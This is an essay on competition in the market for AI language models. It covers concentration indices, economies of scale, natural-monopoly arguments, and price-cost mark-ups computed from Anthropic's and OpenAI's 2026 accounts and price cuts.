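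Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level when measured by number of business customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company. The Ramp index uses bills from 70,000 companies, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In October, 44.8 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These percentages overlap, so we can't square and add them to get a concentration index. Only 56.8 percent of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least half of those must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Customer counts also give a company that buys one subscription the same weight as a company that spends millions, and Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive.

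Narrowing the market to coding tools does not make it less concentrated. Rojas (*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, 2026) reports that two companies receive 70 percent of enterprise coding spending, with one far ahead. Even if their shares were equal, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 2,450.

OpenAI was second in enterprise API spending, but *The AI spending flip* (Axios, March 2026) described its chatbot as the most popular among consumers and reported that the company was losing money on them because it subsidised their use. OpenAI was also the larger business overall, expecting $25 billion in revenue that year compared with $19 billion for Anthropic. Popularity is a poor guide to market power here, because people who use a free chatbot can also try a rival's for free.

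### How long the leaders stay in front

Unlike the snapshots above, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks the market over time. It finds that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. Du calls the latest figure moderately concentrated, which is correct under the 2010 thresholds but not under the current one. Menlo Ventures finds that concentration has risen, but Du's shares probably reflect use more than spending, since they give DeepSeek 13 percent, far more than its share in the spending data. The periods also differ. OpenAI lost its early dominance between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic then pulled ahead.

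Menlo Ventures' earlier figures show the same reversal. In 2023 OpenAI had half of the enterprise market. By the middle of 2025 it had 25 percent and Anthropic led with 32 percent, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. OpenAI's 2023 share therefore did not indicate a lasting monopoly.

Shares of tokens can change greatly within a few months. On Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek's share rose from less than 1 percent in April 2026 to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40 percent to 11 percent. In July, 81 percent of tokens went to models that the gateway had not offered six months earlier. Yet Anthropic received more than 60 percent of the spending in every month that Vercel measured. Rapid turnover among models is therefore weak evidence that the company receiving most of the spending is at risk of losing its lead.

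There are still signs of pressure on the leaders. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp customers grew by 2.2 percentage points in October. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's on OpenRouter on November 30 for the first time that year, though this was only one day on one marketplace. Measured by spending, business access to models is highly concentrated under every market definition for which there are good figures, but the enterprise leader has already changed once in three years. Anthropic's lead would worry customers more if it lasted while rivals offered equally good models for less.

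### Ownership ties between AI labs and cloud companies

The index treats every company as an independent rival, but some of these companies own stakes in others. Google sells its own Gemini models, holds a stake in Anthropic and rents computing power to it. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which uses Amazon's chips and data centres to train its models. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models through Azure.

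Such a stake can weaken competition even if the investor does not control the company. When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google loses a sale but gains a little as a shareholder in Anthropic, so it has slightly less reason to cut its price. Counting Google and Anthropic as one company would raise the index based on Menlo Ventures' figures from 4,067 to 5,057. That is an upper limit, because Google is a minority shareholder and does not set Anthropic's prices.

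The ties also make it easy to count one seller several times. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* estimates each host's share of revenue, and lists Anthropic at 17.0 percent and a separate Claude service on Amazon's cloud at 6.5 percent. Customers can choose between the two, but Demirer and colleagues found that hosts charge almost identical prices for the same closed model, probably because their contracts with the developer require it. For closed models, it therefore makes more sense to count developers than hosts. Hosts of open-weight models set their own prices, so they do compete.

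*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the index to business relationships between AI companies instead of sales. Its network of model suppliers and their partners includes 1,204 organisations, but the relationships are as concentrated as if fewer than 36 organisations shared them equally. The paper doesn't weight relationships by revenue. According to the paper, revenue figures would probably show more concentration.

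In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers and rights to some of their revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit what the developer did. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost of moving to another cloud, and give the investors access to sensitive information. They did not conclude that any partnership had broken the law.

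In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had a strong influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The decision did not settle whether the partnership harms competition, since a company can influence a rival's decisions without controlling it.

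## Testing whether economies of scale leave room for few providers

According to Menlo Ventures, three developers receive 95 percent of what businesses spend on API access. Whether that lasts depends partly on the cost of entering the market. High prices will attract newcomers if they can match the leaders cheaply, but a newcomer that has to spend billions of dollars before its first sale may see no way to earn the money back, even at those prices.

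### What it costs to build and run a model

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes three kinds of cost. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is a fixed cost because the developer pays it once, however many people use the model. The computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular job, adds a smaller fixed cost for each job. Inference, or running the finished model, adds a cost for every token.

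Fixed costs create economies of scale. Suppose a company spends $4 billion developing a model, and each answer then costs one cent in computing. The average cost per answer is five cents if the company sells 100 billion answers and 1.4 cents if it sells a trillion.

Inference has economies of scale of its own, because providers process many customers' requests in batches. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. If a set of chips costs one cent a second and produces 50 tokens a second for one customer, a million tokens cost $200. With a hundred customers at once, the same chips might produce 4,000 tokens a second in total, and a million tokens would cost $2.50. A provider with little traffic can't fill its batches, so it pays more per token. But once the batches are full, a provider that doubles its traffic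 needs twice as many chips, so its cost per token stops falling. Batching therefore puts very small providers at a disadvantage, but hardly affects whether a fourth or fifth large one can compete.

One model can also correct an essay, plan a holiday and find errors in code. The saving from using one investment for several products is an economy of scope. It favours general developers over specialists, since a company that trained a large model only for translation would have to recover the whole cost from translation customers.

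### When one company is cheaper than two

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than two or more firms. Economists express this by saying that costs are subadditive. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then for every way of dividing Q between two firms:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

In the example above, one company can supply a trillion answers for $14 billion. Two companies with equally good models need $18 billion between them, because each has to develop its own.

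*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, answers that high fixed costs are not enough to make a natural monopoly. In its example, once a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. This comparison doesn't work for a trained model, because a model is non-rival. A developer that runs out of capacity has to get more chips, but it can copy the model onto them without training it again. By the strict definition, then, a market for identical models probably is a natural monopoly.

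Goldstein and Salib's argument about proportion is better. If customers wanted ten trillion answers instead of one trillion, computing would cost $100 billion. One company would need $104 billion and two would need $108 billion between them, so the second company would add less than 4 percent to the total. Customers could easily gain more than that from having a choice.

The definition also assumes that the firms sell the same thing. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) include this among their criteria in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Their other criteria are economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs (spending a firm can't recover if it leaves the market) and network effects (a product becoming more valuable as more people use it).

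Korinek and Vipra regard the leading models as close substitutes. In November 2024, on a website where users compare models' answers, the top-ranked model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating the second. Goldstein and Salib think the products differ enough for customers to keep paying for more than one, because some people find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code and another at mathematics. The 55 percent figure is consistent with both views, since users may hardly care which model they get, or about half may strongly prefer one model and the rest the other.

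### How many companies can cover their fixed costs

Even a natural monopoly can have several sellers, because a firm will enter if it expects to cover its own costs, whether or not its entry raises the total. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give a formula for the number of firms, which they take from the economist John Sutton:

n = √(S / F)

Here S is the market's annual revenue and F is each firm's annual fixed cost. The formula assumes that customers spend the same total whatever the price. It also assumes Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price settles where customers buy all the output.

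Under these assumptions, each firm's mark-up is 1/n of the price. A firm with 1/n of the revenue therefore has S/n² left after paying its marginal costs, and firms keep entering until that amount only just covers F. With $100 billion of revenue and fixed costs of $4 billion per firm, there is room for five firms. Each takes in $20 billion and has $4 billion left after paying for computing, which just covers its fixed costs.

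| Market revenue | Fixed cost per firm | Firms | Price of an answer that costs 1 cent to compute | Yearly profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 | 1.25 cents | none |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 | 1.25 cents | none |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 10 | 1.11 cents | none |
| $100 billion | $16 billion | 2 | 2 cents | $9 billion |

If revenue and fixed costs both quadruple, the number of companies stays at five. If only fixed costs quadruple, the formula gives 2.5, which in practice means two. Those two companies each make $9 billion a year beyond their costs, but a third has no reason to enter. If it did, each company would have about $11 billion left after paying for computing, less than the $16 billion it needs to cover its fixed costs. Economies of scale can therefore produce lasting rent without any unfair conduct.

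Competition can also be fiercer than the formula assumes. In Bertrand competition, firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 was close to this, since many observers believed prices barely covered the cost of computing. Customers benefit while prices stay this low, but firms that earn nothing above marginal cost can't pay for training. Those without other income leave the market, until so few firms remain that prices can rise. Very low prices today therefore don't rule out high concentration later.

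### Why a larger market may not bring more sellers

The formula assumes that technology fixes F, as it fixes the cost of the smallest workable factory. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, a 1991 study of twenty food and drink markets in six countries, shows why this assumption can mislead. Salt producers can do little to make people prefer their salt, but breakfast cereal makers can always spend more on advertising, which becomes more profitable when there are more customers to win. As the market grows, existing firms may therefore raise their spending so much that they leave no room for newcomers. Sutton calls this spending an endogenous sunk cost because the firms choose its size.

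In Ford and Stern's numerical example, growth in a small market brings in new firms until there are about three. The firms then start to compete by spending on quality. From that point, the number of firms slowly falls as the market grows, toward a limit of 2.6 with their figures.

AI developers are more like cereal makers than salt producers because they can choose how much to spend on competing. A lab can train a larger model, run more experiments or pay more for researchers. Scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing, make developers fairly confident that the extra spending will buy a better model. Rising revenue may then fund larger training runs instead of making room for a fifth or sixth lab.

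Having fewer sellers doesn't necessarily make customers worse off. In Ford and Stern's example, quality rises faster than price, so customers get more for their money even as the number of firms falls. But Ford and Stern assume that entry keeps profits at zero. And a customer who was satisfied with last year's AI model gains little from higher quality, unless someone still sells the older quality at a low price.

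### Korinek and Vipra on market tipping

Korinek and Vipra first published their argument in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a summary of that version, lists high fixed costs, first-mover advantages, and shortages of talent, data and computing power as forces pushing the market towards natural monopoly. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described the competition as fierce. However, only a handful of those labs were close to the best models of the day.

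Korinek and Vipra kept the warning because they feared that the market could tip. Many digital platform markets of the early 2000s attracted numerous entrants, which accepted years of losses because each hoped to survive. When the losses became unsustainable, most left, and the few that remained began to earn monopoly rents. Korinek and Vipra attribute this pattern to economies of scale and scope, network effects, user data that improves the product, and users' reluctance to switch.

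In AI, they find the first of these forces as strong as it was for platforms, and they expect that reluctance to switch providers will also protect the leaders. Network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Conversations with users supply training data, but this data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that such data can even favour firms that are behind if each additional batch helps less than the one before.

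Korinek and Vipra's main concern was the growth of fixed costs. Spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, so the number of developers that a market of a given size could support was "shrinking fast". They saw rising costs as a reason for several deals in 2024. In one, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. But the market for AI was growing too, and they did not claim to know whether costs or revenue would grow faster.

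### Whether newcomers have to match the leaders' spending

Goldstein and Salib reply that a competitor doesn't have to train the best model. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a much better model, and put the cost of training it at just over $5 million. The essay says catching up is so cheap partly because better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they write, the railways would not have been such a troublesome monopoly. The essay's other reason is that quality rises slowly with the amount of computing used, so a developer that uses far less can still come close to the leader.

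This is compatible with much of what Korinek and Vipra say. Suppose a frontier model costs $4 billion today. At the essay's rate, a follower could match it in a year for about $1.4 billion. If frontier spending triples in the meantime, the leader's new model will cost $12 billion. The follower then spends less than an eighth as much as the leader but sells a model of last year's quality. So competing at the frontier can become harder while competing a year behind it becomes easier. Goldstein and Salib put the actual delay at about six months, and they conclude that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that cheaper models can't yet do.

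DeepSeek's $5 million figure for V3 also leaves out the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but point out that anyone can now repeat the run at that price. That is true for a model as good as V3, but a company that wants to sell something better has to pay for new research or wait for others to do it.

The essay and the RAND study disagree most clearly about the size of fixed costs. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk count research, training data and buying computing power as fixed costs, and treat computing for inference as a less significant variable cost. Goldstein and Salib treat inference as the larger cost. They suggest that OpenAI spent perhaps $1 billion training GPT-5 and about $5 billion on inference, while its 2025 revenue was on track to exceed $13 billion. On those figures, fixed costs are too small to keep new competitors out of the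 market.

But the same figures imply a $7 billion profit for OpenAI, whereas Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier companies were making significant losses. They attribute the losses mainly to research, development and growth. A large part of that spending belongs in F, because a lab that stopped doing research would soon be selling an outdated model. I think the RAND study is right to count research as a fixed cost, and the essay is right that inference is no longer a minor expense for a company with 900 million users.

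Goldstein and Salib also object that the RAND study and other early warnings came before the spread of reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. A lab that relies on this method needs engineers who can design good problems more than it needs conversations with millions of users. That takes away an advantage of large providers, but it does not make entry cheap, because a newcomer has to pay those engineers before it has customers.

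The essay ends its economic argument with a 2045 scenario in which four AI companies each earn $10 trillion a year in revenue at a 1 percent profit, because competition keeps prices barely above the cost of energy and computing. At such prices, the companies would have almost nothing to spend on research. In the Cournot formula, four companies could also make almost no profit, but a 25 percent mark-up would first cover $2.5 trillion of fixed costs at each company. *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay, takes the problem more seriously. It also predicts that competition will push the price of inference towards marginal cost, and it concludes that AI labs will have to look beyond their models for lasting profits.

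### Frontier labs, costs and revenue in 2026

The number of labs at the frontier has hardly changed since 2024. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra ranked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic at the top. Elon Musk had founded xAI in March 2023, and it reached the top three within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. In 2026, Goldstein and Salib name the same four labs and no newcomers, with some doubt about xAI.

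The order within the group does change. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI. By October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was describing a rough patch for Anthropic. His commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), blames the company's slower third-quarter growth partly on how its models compared with those of OpenAI and others.

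Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that predictions of monopoly go beyond the evidence. That is fair for predictions of a single monopolist, but three or four companies can also charge well above marginal cost, as the formula shows. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) is more cautious, finding that large technology companies face some competition from specialised developers of language models but that the structure of AI markets still creates significant risks.

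Revenue has probably grown fast enough to keep four labs in business. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent in three months, which Mowshowitz considers poor for the company. At that rate, revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year. If the whole market grew that fast while fixed costs tripled each year, there would be room for about a fifth more companies each year under the formula. If the market only doubled each year, the number would shrink by about a fifth annually, from five companies to four in the first year.

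The truth may lie in between. Anthropic won some of its new business from rivals, so the whole market grew more slowly than Anthropic did. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion by March 2026, just under double its expected total for 2025. The tripling of costs is a long-run average for training computation, and a lab's whole research budget may grow at a different rate.

Anthropic's finances give some support to both sides. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. It therefore reached the frontier using, on net, only about $10 billion of outside money, which suggests that entry was less expensive than the warnings implied. But it has also committed to about $800 billion of computing, or roughly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of this may go to serving customers, so we can't count all of it as a fixed cost. Still, a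 newcomer matching Anthropic's plans would need far more money than Anthropic has used so far, which looks like the escalation Sutton described.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim. Economies of scale seem to limit the frontier to a handful of companies, but not to one, and they do much less to keep out companies whose models are only as good as the leaders' slightly older ones. How much the leaders can charge depends on how many customers would accept those models instead.

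### Whether better models widen the lead

Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that the older digital platforms did not have. A lab can use its own models to write code and do other research. If those models are better than its rivals', the lab will finish the next version sooner, and that version will speed up its research again. Unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly, the leader could pull so far ahead that it dominates the market.

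Whether the leading AI developer's lead grows depends on how fast rivals can copy it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its models let it work 20 percent faster than a follower. In one year it makes as much progress as the follower would make in 14.4 months, so its lead grows to 8.4 months. If the follower can save 2.4 months a year by copying the leader's discoveries, the lead stays at six months, and if it can save more, it catches up.

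The leader's advantage also depends on whether it sells its best models, because rivals that buy access can use them for many of the same research tasks. If the leader keeps the models for its own researchers, it preserves its advantage but gives up the revenue. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the loop by ensuring that outsiders quickly get access to the leading companies' most capable tools.

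Models already do part of this work. Korinek and Vipra cite Google's 2024 announcement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. But code is only one part of research, and we can't infer from this figure how much sooner the next model will be ready. Even if a model writes a program in minutes, researchers may still wait weeks for a large experiment.

The help can also be expensive. Suppose a researcher uses $1,000 of AI a day at list prices, or $250,000 over 250 working days. A lab that runs its own model pays only for the computing, but a newcomer without a good model would have to buy the help from a competitor or work more slowly. The loop can therefore raise the cost of entry even if it never puts one lab far ahead of the rest.

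Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI with less and less human work, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Companies selling shares have reasons to describe both a great opportunity and every serious risk, so the statement is better evidence of how Anthropic intends to spend its money than of how well the loop will work. It does suggest that Anthropic expects a lab with an ordinary research staff to fall behind.

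Anthropic led in June but struggled in the third quarter, which suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to decide the market. If it were, the leading company should be extending its lead. But the close competition of 2026 is weak evidence about a later time, when models may do most of the research.

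## Comparing prices with costs to look for monopoly pricing

If only a few labs can afford to stay at the frontier, they may be able to charge far more than it costs to serve a customer. We can now check this against company accounts. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares, and OpenAI's had leaked in June.

### The Lerner index and the elasticity of demand

Economists measure the gap between price and cost with the Lerner index, which Abba Lerner proposed in 1934:

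L = (price − marginal cost) / price

The Lerner index is the mark-up over marginal cost as a share of the price. It is zero when a company charges only its marginal cost, and it approaches 1 when marginal cost is a tiny part of the price. A provider that charges three cents for an answer that costs one cent to compute has an index of two thirds.

The index is connected to the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales a company loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. If this provider raises its price by 1 percent, it gains 0.03 cents on every answer it still sells and loses 2 cents on every answer it no longer sells. The increase pays only if sales fall by less than 1.5 percent. So if three cents is already the most profitable price, the elasticity must be 1.5, and in general:

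L = 1 / elasticity

A company whose customers leave easily can't sustain a large mark-up. At an elasticity of 10, the most profitable mark-up is 10 percent of the price. In Cournot competition, each firm's mark-up is its market share divided by the elasticity of the whole market. The 1/n mark-up in the previous section follows from this formula when there are n equal firms and the market elasticity is 1.

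### Anthropic's mark-up of 85 percent

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers' tokens, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If we treat the $2.4 billion as the marginal cost of everything Anthropic sold:

L = (16.28 − 2.4) / 16.28 = 0.85

A year earlier the mark-up was much smaller. Kahn reports that the cost of serving tokens rose by 135 percent over the year, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. That gives an index of about 12 percent. Over the next year, revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. Unless Anthropic changed what it counts as a serving cost, its cost per token fell much faster than its price per token.

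A company whose product is expensive to create and cheap to copy needs a high mark-up to survive, so an index of 85 percent is less alarming here than it would be for a bakery. Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on research, which left about $4.2 billion to cover its other expenses. Those came to about $4.9 billion, so it made an operating loss of $693 million.

The $9.7 billion probably covers Anthropic's whole research budget, including salaries. It can't be only computing and infrastructure for research, as Kahn describes it, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller total for computing of every kind. The correction doesn't change the mark-up, but it means Anthropic spent no more than about $6.5 billion on computing for purposes other than serving customers.

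### How accounting choices change the mark-up

The mark-up depends heavily on which costs we count:

| Cost included | Amount, first half of 2026 | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for customers' tokens | $2.4 billion | 85% |
| All computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | 45% |
| All operating expenses | $17.0 billion | −4% |

Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells investment data, used estimates of computing costs to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent, which is close to the middle row of the table. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) uses the figure in the table's top row. The top row is the better estimate of the Lerner index because Anthropic would not have to train another model to answer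 one more question.

But the $2.4 billion reflects average cost, and the next token may cost more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing that it rented at short notice, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If serving extra customers requires chips that cost twice the average, marginal cost rises from 15 to 30 cents per dollar of revenue, and the index falls to 70 percent.

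The opposite happens when chips stand idle. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of its computing contracts by value. When it has to pay for a chip even if nobody uses it, serving another customer on that chip costs little more than the electricity. A shortage of chips can therefore lower the index, and a surplus can raise it, without any change in competition. A surplus would also give Anthropic a strong reason to cut prices, since almost any sale would be better than leaving a chip idle.

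The figure also depends on how a developer accounts for sales through cloud companies. Anthropic counts the full amount a customer pays as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026)). Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and the computing costs $15. The mark-up is 85 percent if the $20 counts as a selling expense and 65 percent if it counts as a cost of supply. If the developer counts only the $80 it receives as revenue, the mark-up is 81 percent.

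Anthropic's largest reported loss, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, is mostly unrelated to its prices because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and other financing arrangements. Investors' claims on the company had become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as an expense.

### Whether Anthropic or OpenAI earns lasting excess returns

A better sign of monopoly is a return on investment that stays above the cost of capital, which is what investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Suppose investors put $100 billion into a lab and could earn 15 percent a year on an equally risky investment. If the lab makes $15 billion a year after all its costs, including research, it earns no rent. If it makes $40 billion year after year and rivals can't bring that down, the extra $25 billion a year is rent.

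Anthropic has not come close to showing this. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third on revenue of $17.0 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic was still profitable on an adjusted basis, with a margin of 15 percent, down from 19 percent. That works out to about $2.5 billion for the quarter. But the adjustment leaves out $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, as well as the shares that Anthropic gives its staff. The donation charges may be unusual, but the shares are an ordinary cost of running the company, because staff would want higher salaries without them.

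The accounts may also understate a growing lab's profits, because they count research as a cost as soon as the company pays for it. Suppose a lab spent $1 billion on research last year and $4 billion this year, and each year's research produces a model that sells for two years. The accounts show a research cost of $4 billion this year, but spreading each year's spending over two years would reduce that to $2.5 billion. The correction is smaller if models go out of date within months, as many have.

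OpenAI's finances are much worse. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Those for early 2026 come from *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information.

| Company and period | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Mark-up | Research | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
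| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7bn | $2.65bn | 28% | $7.8bn | $8.8bn |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $7.5bn | 43% | $19.2bn | $20.9bn |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7bn | $3.5bn | 39% | $8.6bn | $9.3bn |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | $2.4bn | 85% | $9.7bn | $0.7bn |

These accounts help settle the dispute between the RAND study and Goldstein and Salib over fixed costs. OpenAI's research budget for 2025 was about two and a half times its cost of revenue, whereas Goldstein and Salib treated inference as the larger cost.

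The figures also show how hard it is to infer market power from a mark-up. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to many of the same businesses, yet Anthropic's mark-up is more than twice as large. Businesses may be willing to pay more for Anthropic's models. But OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, and if it counts the computing they use as a cost of revenue, its mark-up on paying customers is higher than the figure in the table.

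Anthropic's share price is better evidence for the fear of monopoly. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, many times the money it had raised. PitchBook calculates that to justify this valuation, Anthropic would need gross margins of 40 to 50 percent and annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. If newcomers could enter freely and compete away any return above the cost of capital, a lab would be worth roughly what it cost to build. Investors are therefore betting that something will protect Anthropic's future profits, but they may be wrong.

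### Why the measured elasticity does not fit the formula

If 85 percent is Anthropic's most profitable mark-up, the formula implies an elasticity of 1 / 0.85, or about 1.2. Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticities just above one on OpenRouter, but their estimates measure something else, so the similar numbers do not show that AI companies already charge the full monopoly price.

Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model. When one host changed its price from one day to the next, they looked at how its token sales changed relative to the other hosts' sales. Closed models add little to this comparison because their hosts charge almost identical prices and rarely change them. The resulting estimate mostly describes hosts of open-weight models, so it can't show how many customers Anthropic would lose by raising the price of Claude.

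It also covers only a short period. A company that built its software around one host may do nothing on the day the price goes up, then move its work a month later. The formula requires the full response, because a seller that sets a price for a year cares about all the customers it will lose that year.

Applying the formula to the hosts themselves shows the problem. At an elasticity of 1.1, the most profitable mark-up is 91 percent of the price, so a host would charge 11 times its marginal cost. That is hard to believe when more than 20 companies host some of these models and any of them could win customers by charging less.

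Another problem, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge they could not fully remove, is that prices respond to demand as well as affecting it. If a host raises its price on days when it expects heavy traffic, the increase will appear to have little effect on sales, and the estimated elasticity will be too low.

Finally, the formula assumes that a company is trying to maximize its current profit. A company that wants to attract customers for later will charge less than the formula predicts, and so will one that fears an investigation or a new competitor. In these cases, even a perfect estimate of today's elasticity would not reveal the price the company eventually intends to charge.

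The estimate is still useful for its original purpose. With an elasticity just above one, a 10 percent price cut soon raises use by slightly more than 10 percent, so total spending hardly changes. The rapid growth in AI spending must therefore come mainly from something other than customers' immediate response to lower prices, such as better models and new uses for them.

### The price cuts of June to September 2026

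Prices of leading closed models fell sharply in the summer of 2026. The table, based on *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), gives prices in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is stored text, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

| Date | Event | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 30 | 0.50 |
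| June 26 | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model | 1 | 6 | 0.10 |
| June 30 | Anthropic announces Sonnet 5 at a temporary price, made permanent on August 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| July 24 | Anthropic announces Opus 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.50 |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| August 21 | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | 4 | 20 | 0.40 |
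| September 1 | Anthropic announces Fable 5.1, with cached input 75% cheaper than before | 10 | 50 | 0.25 |
| September 3 | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| September 22 | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| September 22 | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| September 22 | Anthropic announces Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| September 29 | OpenAI announces GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |

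OpenAI's small model became about 90 percent cheaper in three months. The GPT-5.6 price cuts also differed from past practice. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models had kept their launch price while they were on sale, and that companies usually offered a better model at the old price instead of cutting the existing model's price.

The price of cached input matters a great deal for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. Suppose a coding agent sends 98,000 cached tokens and 1,000 new ones, and receives 1,000 in reply. With Fable 5, the model before Fable 5.1, this costs 15.8 cents, including 9.8 cents for the cached text. With Fable 5.1 it costs about 8.5 cents, a saving of 47 percent, although the prices of new input and output are the same. Woolf puts the saving at 70 to 75 percent, assuming that cached text makes up nearly all of an agent's bill.

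### Prices per token, per task and at the frontier

A customer who wants a bug fixed cares about the price of the fix, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. That price can rise even when list prices fall. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, the fix becomes 50 percent more expensive.

Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model on OpenRouter at each level of benchmark performance, and found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. At a steady rate, that is about 32-fold a year, so $1 worth of input would cost about three cents a year later. These prices are per input token, so they do not account for any increase in the number of tokens newer models use for the same task.

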